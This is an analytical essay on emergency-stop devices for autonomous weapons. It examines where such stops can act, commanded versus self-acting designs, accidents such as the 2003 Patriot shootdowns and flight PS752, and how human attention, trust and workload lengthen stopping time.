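# Emergency deactivation of autonomous weapons and the choice of system-inhibiting devices

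## What is a system-inhibiting device?

A system-inhibiting device, popularly called a "kill switch", is any device that stops a weapon, or one of its dangerous functions, outside its normal sequence of operation. Factories have similar devices, such as the red button that cuts the power to a lathe, and smartphone owners can disable a stolen phone. On an autonomous weapon, the device is meant to end an attack that has gone wrong or is about to. It may be a button on a control panel, a coded radio message, or a timer inside a munition that nobody controls after launch.

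Roberto Gallo, a Brazilian defence industry executive, and Thiago Carneiro, a Brazilian foreign ministry official, defined a kill switch as "any resource that shuts down or disables a system when so decided". Their essay appeared in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which FUNAG, a foundation linked to Brazil's foreign ministry, published in 2020. They add that one system may have many such switches, some for a person beside it and some for a person far away. The words "when so decided" imply that somebody makes the decision at the time, so the definition excludes timers. A wider definition that includes them is more useful for weapons, because some weapons operate beyond any operator's reach.

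### The weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (apply force to) targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it covers old radar-guided guns as well as drones that run on machine learning. *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva, uses the same three verbs. Under that draft, a weapon is still autonomous when a person has set its target parameters. No treaty fixes the definition yet. In November 2026 states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding one, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

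Three existing weapons illustrate the difference between autonomous and remotely piloted weapons. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, is autonomous in its automatic mode, when it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on whatever meets the criteria the crew has set. The Israeli Harpy is also autonomous. It is a loitering munition, a small explosive-carrying aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target. It looks for radar transmissions and dives onto the source. The MQ-9 Reaper, by contrast, is a remotely piloted drone. Its crew sits at a ground station, watches the video, chooses the target and releases the weapon. An autopilot may do much of the flying, but this does not make the Reaper an autonomous weapon, because flying is not one of the three functions.

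Militaries already use weapons of the first two sorts against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The paper also warns that states are loosening the limits on where and against what they use such weapons.

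These weapons are hard to supervise because of the gap between activation and attack. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. A Reaper crew can call off a bad strike by not firing, whereas a Harpy crew makes its last ordinary decision at launch, possibly before the eventual target has switched on its radar.

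Some weapons can be either semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how they are used. In the same FUNAG volume, Karl Chang of the US Department of Defense describes a missile that can recognise tanks. US practice classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and find tanks by itself. In September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks told delegates that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. Capability seems the safer guide for anyone fitting a stop. A missile that can search for its own target on one mission needs a stop that works on that mission, even if crews usually choose the target themselves.

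### Where the human stands

A person can approve each attack, supervise the weapon with the power to interrupt it, or be absent once the weapon is on its way. Specialists call these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

Boulanin and colleagues classify a weapon as remotely controlled, not autonomous, if a person approves each attack. But if software lists targets for a person to choose from, or picks one for a person to confirm, and the person merely rubber-stamps the result, they consider the weapon autonomous in practice. They describe such systems as "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

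A supervisor watches while the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, and can veto a target, override the weapon, abort the task or switch the weapon off. If the supervisor is distracted or confused and does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas it would not happen if each attack needed a person's approval. The inhibiting device therefore matters much more for a supervised weapon, because it is the only way the supervisor's judgement can have any effect.

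The absent position covers weapons that nobody is watching or that nobody can reach. Designers build some munitions this way, and others lose their supervisor during a mission when an enemy jams the radio link. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that planners who expect jamming need other controls, such as a narrower range of targets and a fail-safe inside the weapon. They also note that the position can change by design. A weapon may need little watching in transit but needs much more once it is armed and searching.

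### What the device is not

An ordinary shutdown turns a machine off in an orderly way and leaves it undamaged. Engineers design an emergency stop to abort the operation as quickly as possible, even if that wrecks the machine, and to be simple enough for a panicking operator to use.

A safety catch also prevents firing, but it acts before the attack. It keeps the weapon inert until someone releases it, which is a normal step in using the weapon. The catch then has no further effect unless someone can put it back on. The inhibiting device has to act on a weapon that is already live.

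The measure most similar to a system-inhibiting device is the recall order, which tells a working weapon to break off and come back. The weapon has to receive the order, process it correctly and navigate home, and it may stay armed the whole way. A recall order is therefore unreliable when the weapon's computer or navigation has failed. However, Boulanin and colleagues list "return to a specific area" alongside stopping and self-destruction among the fail-safe responses that designers can build in. Such a return fits the definition of an inhibiting device only if it also blocks the weapon from firing on the way, because returning alone just changes the weapon's route.

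### Where a stop can act

To do harm, a weapon needs power, usually has to move or aim, and has to sense and select a target. It also has to release something that reaches the target and, in most cases, explodes. A stop can interrupt this sequence at any point, and that point determines which functions still work.

| Point | What the stop does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Cuts the supply to the whole weapon or to one part | Momentum, and any part with its own battery |
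| Movement | Halts the engine, the steering or a gun mount | Sensing, target selection, and firing from where the weapon stands |
| Sensing | Switches off the radar, camera or seeker | Movement on the last course, and an attack on a position already in memory |
| Target selection | Blocks the software from taking new targets | An engagement already under way |
| Weapon release | Blocks the trigger, launcher or bomb rack | Movement and tracking, and everything already fired |
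| Fuze (the part that sets off the warhead) | Keeps the warhead from exploding | The flight and impact of the munition, and unexploded material on the ground |
| Munition in flight | Destroys, disables or diverts it after launch | Falling debris, and a launcher that can fire again |

If an operator cuts the motor of a loitering munition that is diving towards a civilian lorry, the munition can still glide into it. The wings still carry it, the seeker and guidance may have their own battery, and the warhead is armed. If the command also disables the guidance and the munition misses the lorry, it still comes down elsewhere with a live fuze. Preventing the explosion requires a stop that also acts on the fuze, and even then a heavy object falls from the sky. To know what a switch marked "off" will do, an operator therefore needs a written list of the functions it stops.

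A crew may also want only a partial stop. If a ship's gun has locked onto a friendly aircraft, blocking weapon release ends the danger but lets the radar keep tracking, and the crew may need that radar for the next real missile. Blocking release also works whatever caused the error, whether a bad sensor reading, a software fault or a wrong setting. A stop on target selection helps only if the engagement has not yet passed that stage. However, acting as late as weapon release leaves little time, and neither stop affects rounds that have already left the barrel.

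Sometimes the stop belongs outside the weapon. Chang gives the example of counter-battery radar, which works out where enemy shells are coming from so that other units can fire back. The radar is not itself a weapon, but if it reports a wrong location, stopping one gun leaves every other gun with that location, so the better remedy is to cut off the radar's reports.

### Commanded and self-acting stops

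A person triggers a commanded stop, either on the weapon itself or over a communication link. The weapon or its munition triggers a self-acting stop when a set condition is met. The condition may be that time runs out, the weapon leaves its permitted area, the link fails or the system detects a fault of its own. Boulanin and colleagues describe users adjusting these conditions before launch. Trains have long had both kinds of stop: an emergency brake that the driver applies, and a "dead man's switch" that stops the train if the driver lets go.

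Self-acting devices in munitions take three forms. A self-destruction device destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation device makes the munition inoperable but leaves it in one piece. Self-deactivation occurs when a component the munition needs, such as a battery, permanently runs out. The GGE on LAWS draft lists all three alongside timely deactivation, joined by "and/or", so a state could follow the draft by using a self-acting device, timely deactivation, or both.

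The two kinds fail in different circumstances. A commanded stop needs a person who is paying attention, understands what is happening and can still reach the weapon. Gallo and Carneiro observe that a stop command needs to carry only a single bit of information, so it can pass over a very narrow channel. But a real message also has to prove who sent it, and the operator needs much more than one bit coming back to know that a stop is needed. If the link can carry the command but not this information, the operator can stop the weapon but has no basis for deciding to do so.

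A self-acting stop works without a communications link or an operator's attention, but it triggers only under conditions that someone chose beforehand. For example, a munition might match an ambulance to its profile of an armoured vehicle while it is inside its permitted area, within its time limit and detecting no fault. The stop would not trigger, although a person watching the video would see the mistake at once.

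The kind of stop a weapon can have depends largely on the human's role. If nobody is in contact with the weapon after launch, it can only have self-acting stops. A supervised weapon can also have a stop operated by a human, and it needs both kinds if the enemy may jam the link. A remotely piloted drone's crew can prevent an attack by withholding approval, but the drone still needs some stop because it can fly out of control.

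### Safe state and stopping time

Engineers call the condition in which a stopped machine does the least harm its safe state. A lathe is harmless once the power is off and the spindle is still. A weapon's safe state depends on the type of weapon, and switching the weapon off is not always the right way to reach it. An armed ground vehicle can stand still with its gun locked. A ship's gun can cease fire and point away from other vessels. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its safe state may be a landing, a slow circle over empty ground or a deliberate crash where nobody lives, and which of these does the least harm can change during a flight. The designer has to settle the safe state before choosing the device, since the device is only a means of reaching it.

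Stopping time is the time from the start of the dangerous behaviour until the weapon can do no further harm. It is much longer than the time a switch takes to work. A person or a sensor first has to notice the fault. If a person is in charge, they have to decide to act, and their command has to reach the device. The device then operates, and the weapon has to slow down, turn away or come to earth. Boulanin and colleagues call the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's execution of it "latency", which is only the middle part of stopping time. If operators are slow to recognise the fault, shortening the latency makes little difference to the total. Stopping time also includes the remaining flight of any shells fired before the device was activated.

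## What happened in accidents where an automated weapon had to be stopped?

In most publicly recorded accidents, nobody tried to stop the weapon because nobody realised in time that it was attacking the wrong target. The best-documented cases involve the Patriot, a US air and missile defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a training ground, and an officer may have tried to stop it. In 2020, an Iranian crew shot down an airliner after failing to reach their commanders.

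### What a Patriot crew could stop

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so a crew that spots a mistake can stop the attack before or after launch.

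Hawley criticizes the Patriot's automatic mode for being close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system for nuclear war, where planners would tolerate a very high risk of mistakes. The Army initially told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to take part in each step.

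In 2003 the Patriot's task was again to intercept ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, rated eight of nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so a misidentification was likely even if the chance of one was very small each time. The Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but it suited this war poorly because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

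### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen in the Tornado instantly. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

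The Patriot crew could have held fire but saw no reason to, because they believed that a missile was about to hit them and were following the rules for self-defence. The airmen did not know they were in danger. Their IFF had a fault, most likely a kind of power failure that might not show in the cockpit.

The US military news item *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" after the aircraft's IFF failed. The British board agreed about the IFF but listed seven other contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to match a descending jet. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all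 coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was operating on its own, not that a machine was making the decision.

The board also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A device that briefly delayed launch might have saved the aircraft, but if the target had been a missile, the delay would have used up part of the one minute the crew had. Criteria written for the Iraqi threat could have prevented the error without delaying launch. An automatic stop triggered by internal faults would not have activated, because the Patriot was applying its criteria correctly.

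### The launchers on standby

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, without casualties. People attacked by mistake have no access to the weapon's own stop, though this pilot had a missile to use instead.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a further check before a Patriot engaged anything. Hawley reports that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. This blocked weapon release but let the system stay in automatic mode and keep tracking. It could not engage until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

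On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars could generate such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. A second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and decided that it was itself the target.

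The tactical director at the battalion command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched to its own seeker, which picked up one of the F/A-18s. The impact killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

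Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Lifting the block also opened fire. A better device would have required a second decision to launch, for instance by switching the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher left standby. Even a warning on the director's screen that the next step would fire a missile might have been enough.

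It is harder to say whether the second decision would have been right. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Operators that confident might well have confirmed the launch. However, an Army board found that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. If the board was right, a pause before launch might have revealed the same evidence. Hawley dismisses the board's finding as hindsight and considers the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

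The sources also disagree about what was ordered. According to the Post, Central Command's summary said that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, nobody meant to order anyone to fire. Both may be describing the same instruction, because Hawley calls the instruction to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", and the summary may have recorded its effect rather than its wording. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention launchers on standby, and its full report is secret.

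The standby story therefore rests on Hawley's account. He was well placed to know what happened, because the Army asked his laboratory to study the accidents. But he does not claim to have been in the command post, and he had a position to defend, having warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992. I still think his account is the most likely explanation of how a safeguard failed within days of its introduction.

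After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, stopped them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was very effective, and there were no further launches in the war. But it also removed much of the protection the Patriots offered, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Failing to intercept a missile can be deadly. In 1991, according to *Machine Failing*, a software timing error left a Patriot unable to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia.

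Most of the changes that followed were meant to show more clearly what was in the sky. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists better software for classifying objects and satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters. None of the changes it lists concerns the step from standby to ready. Hawley credits the Army with adding oversight of engagement decisions and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. He reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script.

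### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, in South Africa's Northern Cape, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Two early accounts of how long it fired are contradictory.

*9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), the first published account, appeared the day after the accident. It described a computerised gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of explosive shells around the firing position until its two 250-round magazines were empty. An officer risked her life trying to stop the gun but could not. Three days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

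The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined the two versions, so that the gun ran out of ammunition within that eighth of a second. To empty two full magazines in that time, the gun would have had to fire 4,000 rounds a second, far more than any gun of this kind can. Either the burst lasted much longer than the minister told parliament, or the gun fired only a few shells.

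Whether anyone could have used a stop depends on which account is right. If the minister's figure is correct, nobody could have reached a control before the burst ended, because people need about a fifth of a second to react even to a signal they are waiting for. If the newspaper was right, there was time to act, but anyone using a control on the gun itself would have had to approach the swinging barrels. In that case, a second switch some distance away might have saved lives.

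The cause was also in dispute. Early theories included a software glitch, and the minister told parliament that technicians had finished repairing the gun just before the accident. In January 2008 a board of inquiry under a retired major general, Johan Jooste, announced that the cause was a mechanical failure on gun 124. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, locates the failure where the lever that selects hand or motor operation meets the traverse, the mechanism that turns the gun sideways. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and a separate police investigation both ruled out software and human negligence. Some press accounts say the army accused the manufacturer of keeping quiet about the weakness.

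The Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that, a month before the board's findings came out, the soldiers' union called on the army to withdraw similar weapons until independent ballistics experts had certified them. The army did stop firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft weapons while the board was at work, according to a parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website. Stopping the whole fleet is sensible when nobody knows whether the next gun has the same defect.

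The eight guns at Lohatla stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, so a gun that turned sideways would point at its neighbours. A cut-out that blocks firing whenever the barrels leave their permitted arc would address this danger. It does not depend on anyone reacting, and if the gun swings before it fires, the cut-out acts before the first shot. It would need its own sensor on the barrels, because a broken linkage can make the gun's controls register the wrong barrel position. Solid metal blocks that keep the gun from turning too far would be simpler still. Neither measure could stop a shell already fired, and if the gun was firing when the part failed, a round or two might escape before a cut-out took effect.

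If the board was right about the cause, no computer chose those soldiers as targets, and the same failure could have happened on a gun with no autonomy. The Lohatla accident is good evidence of how quickly a powered weapon can kill the people beside it, but we can learn little from it about machines that select targets.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range air defence system, at Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and it expected retaliation. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, reconstructs the event from press reports and Iranian statements. Iran's air defence network had repeatedly warned its crews of incoming cruise missiles. The operator mistook the airliner for one and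 asked for permission to fire, but jamming or heavy network traffic blocked the request. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data before firing.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain whether the Tor was in automatic mode. The study argues that manual mode is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the automatic criteria should have distinguished them. Either way, losing contact with headquarters did not stop the crew from launching. A device that automatically blocked launches whenever contact was lost would have let the airliner pass.

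Such a stop would also let a real cruise missile through, and an enemy who jammed the network could disarm the air defences. Iran could have avoided much of this dilemma by closing its airspace to airliners that night, which no device on a launcher can do. Iranian officials blamed human error. *Meaning-less Human Control* objects that snap decisions are a normal part of operating these systems, and that even well-trained crews have a limited view of what is happening. The Tornado case supports this objection, because that crew was fully trained and had six times as long to decide as the Iranian crew.

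### A control the crew lost track of

An accident at sea is more instructive about the design of controls, although it involved no weapon. On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned sharply to port and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* recounts that the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode about an hour earlier. This mode allowed crew in different parts of the ship to take over steering, and people on board became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The steering commands were on touch screens, which sailors told investigators they regularly disabled to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They also said they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to read.

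When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Operators of a weapon with several stop controls could run into the same trouble if they cannot tell which station is in charge or have become used to dismissing the weapon's warnings. A fixed physical switch that works in every mode would avoid much of this trouble. It would not have helped the Patriot or Tor crews, because they did not know they needed to stop the weapon.

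### How far the record can be trusted

The public record is limited, and governments control most of it. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18, and the summary did not explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a much faster missile. *Meaning-less Human Control* warns that defence ministries and manufacturers are unlikely to publish failed tests. At least sixty states have operated the systems it covers, but much of the detailed evidence on stopping such weapons comes from one army's experience in one short war.

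Successful stops are even harder to find, because they leave no wreckage and usually no inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal close calls from the 1991 war. Without a count of the engagements that crews halted in time, nobody can work out how often stops succeed. The known cases probably make stops look less reliable than they are, since almost all of them are failures.

Investigators also tend to study the people who fired more closely than the equipment they used. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner using Aegis, its automated combat system. *Machine Failing* notes that the 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never to RCA, the company that developed the system. The article traces many such accidents to development programmes that consult operators only when it is too late to change the design. For example, tests had already shown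 that the Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. An inquiry that examines only the crew will rarely establish whether a different control would have worked.

It is unclear how well old accidents apply to new weapons. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, complained that four years of diplomatic talks had treated the risks of autonomous weapons largely in theory, and it turned to recent battlefield experience instead. That experience is relevant, since ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts the Patriot and Aegis in the same class as the Phalanx and the Harpy. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judged in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that few if any deployed weapons were autonomous "in any general way".

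The Patriot classified targets by criteria that people had written down, so the British board could later identify which were faulty. Investigators may have no such list for a weapon that learned to recognise targets from examples. The Patriot, the Tor and the Lohatla gun also had crews at the controls or close by, whereas a loitering munition far behind enemy lines has nobody near it and may have no working link to its operators.

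## How quickly can a person stop an autonomous weapon?

A person who is already watching the right screen can probably stop a weapon within a few seconds. That is quick enough for a ground vehicle moving at walking pace, but a rapid-firing gun can do a lot of damage in that time. Most of the delay comes from noticing the fault and deciding to act, so a faster switch or radio saves little time. Human delays also vary much more than mechanical ones, and they grow during long, uneventful watches and when one operator oversees many vehicles.

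### The four parts of stopping time

When a person commands the stop, the time it takes has four parts: noticing the dangerous behaviour, deciding to stop it, transmitting the command, and the device taking effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses a coarser division into monitoring and intervention. The finer division makes it easier to see where to focus effort, because better displays speed up noticing, clear rules speed up deciding, and better engineering speeds up transmission and the device's effect.

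The harm done before the stop is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the sum of the four times:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (noticing + deciding + transmission + taking effect)

Suppose an autonomous gun starts firing 10 rounds a second at the wrong target. The operator takes 2 seconds to notice and 1.5 seconds to decide to stop it, the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and the inhibiting device takes 0.3 seconds to work. These invented figures add up to 4 seconds, so the gun fires 40 rounds before it stops.

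| Part | Time | Rounds fired meanwhile | Rounds saved by halving the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2.0 s | 20 | 10 |
| Deciding | 1.5 s | 15 | 7.5 |
| Transmission | 0.2 s | 2 | 1 |
| Taking effect | 0.3 s | 3 | 1.5 |

Even if the link and the device worked instantly, the gun would still fire 35 rounds instead of 40. Halving the time a person takes to notice the problem would reduce the total further, to 30. Lowering the rate of fire to 5 rounds a second would reduce it from 40 to 20, although a gun that slow might be useless against missiles.

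Decision time is harder to shorten safely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out a real signal from noise. Someone who reacts to weaker signs will miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms. If commanders told operators to stop the gun at the first doubt, the operators would save part of the 1.5 seconds but make more false stops.

A supervisor may also never notice a fault, and then the other three parts never begin. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined incidents involving software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In 152 of 695 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In others, people saw the problem, but the agent finished before anyone could reasonably react. Because these were civilian programs and all the incidents were failures, the proportions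 can't be used to estimate how often weapon supervisors would miss a fault.

### A weapon that strikes once

The formula suits a gun, which does harm at a fairly steady rate. A loitering munition does all its harm on impact, so the four parts together have to fit into the time before then.

A munition might search for 20 minutes and then dive for six seconds. If the operator can see the mistake only when the dive begins, and stopping the munition takes four seconds, as in the gun example, a two-second lapse in attention would use up the remaining time. But if the screen shows during the search that the munition has chosen a bus as its target, the operator may have minutes to stop it.

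The most useful improvement is therefore an earlier warning. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) suggests safeguards that always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene or authorise before an attack starts. A ten-second pause between selecting a target and diving would raise the margin in this example from two seconds to twelve. The military drawback is that a moving target may get away during the pause.

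The 20 minutes of searching are less of an advantage than they appear, because the operator has little to do during that time and people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens.

### Long watches

In 1943, the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that his volunteers watched a simulated radar display for infrequent signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first half hour. Many later experiments found the same decline.

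A recent experiment gave a milder result. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The autopilot changed the aircraft's speed, height, heading or flaps every 8 to 92 seconds, and the volunteers judged whether each change followed a simple rule. They responded slightly more slowly after longer waits. If the fitted slope is in seconds, responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest. Accuracy was about 90 per cent and did not credibly decline during the session.

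This is only limited reassurance, because the analysis left out every change to which a volunteer did not respond. The paper gives the share left out as about 10 per cent, but its totals imply about 16 per cent, since 12 people each had 152 changes to judge and the analysis covers 1,533 responses. For a stop device, the missing responses matter most. The volunteers also had a break halfway through and saw a change about every 35 seconds on average, whereas a weapon supervisor might wait months for a fault.

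An alarm that detects when a supervisor's attention has drifted is still some way off. Ficarella and colleagues tried to predict slow responses from eye movements in the preceding seconds, but their best result was 56 per cent correct, when guessing would give 50. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people checking the work of software agents, found that physiological measures varied too much between participants to serve as a general indicator.

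The same experiment tested how long people stay alert after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and checking software differs from supervising a weapon. But many participants who missed a defect were highly confident in their work, so a supervisor's confidence that a weapon is working properly may be weak evidence that it is.

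### Losing the picture

A supervisor who notices that something is wrong may still not understand what it is. Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. According to Boulanin and colleagues, operators who have only been monitoring a system often cannot regain this awareness quickly enough in an emergency. The problem contributed to the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot suddenly handed control back to the pilots. After the Patriot shootdowns, the commander in charge asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

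When operators lose awareness, the deciding time in the formula increases. An operator who sees a gun turn unexpectedly has to work out whether it is tracking a real missile, which may take much longer than the 1.5 seconds in the example.

Practice helps people stop a weapon quickly, but they get very little of it from supervising a machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight needs, leaving people least prepared for rare events, when those skills matter most. Boulanin and colleagues consider continuous training the only way for operators to keep their skills. If so, a crew that practised stopping the weapon only when it entered service may be much slower a year later.

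### Trusting the machine too much

Boulanin and colleagues report that operators monitor a system less closely the more reliable they believe it to be. Supervisors may therefore be slower to stop a more accurate weapon when it makes a mistake.

An older experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, shows how strong this trust can be. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, but participants did not know it was guessing. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. Some deference was reasonable, because participants were unsure of their memory and could not check the answer.

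People defer less to advice when they can check it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates estimated from the statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

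Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this early advantage.

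Distrust could also be a problem if an operator dismisses a correct warning that the weapon is malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it may count people who kept an answer that was already right. They analysed about as many trials as one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice.

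The experiment also could not measure the mistake that matters most for the supervisor of an autonomous weapon, which is failing to intervene when nothing prompts them to. Participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice, a limitation that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

### One operator and many drones

All of these problems get worse when one person supervises several weapons. Suppose an operator watches 20 drones, looking at each in turn for three seconds. A full round takes a minute, so on average half a minute passes before the operator looks at a drone that has gone wrong. The stopping time rises from 4 seconds to about 34, even though the link and the device are the same. A software fault that affected several drones would also raise the rate of harm, but the operator would probably look at a faulty one sooner.

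Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes it as depending on how long a robot can go without attention compared with how long each round of attention takes. If each drone can operate unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage about seven. That calculation works for routine tasks that can wait, but it is a poor guide to emergencies because two drones may need stopping at the same moment.

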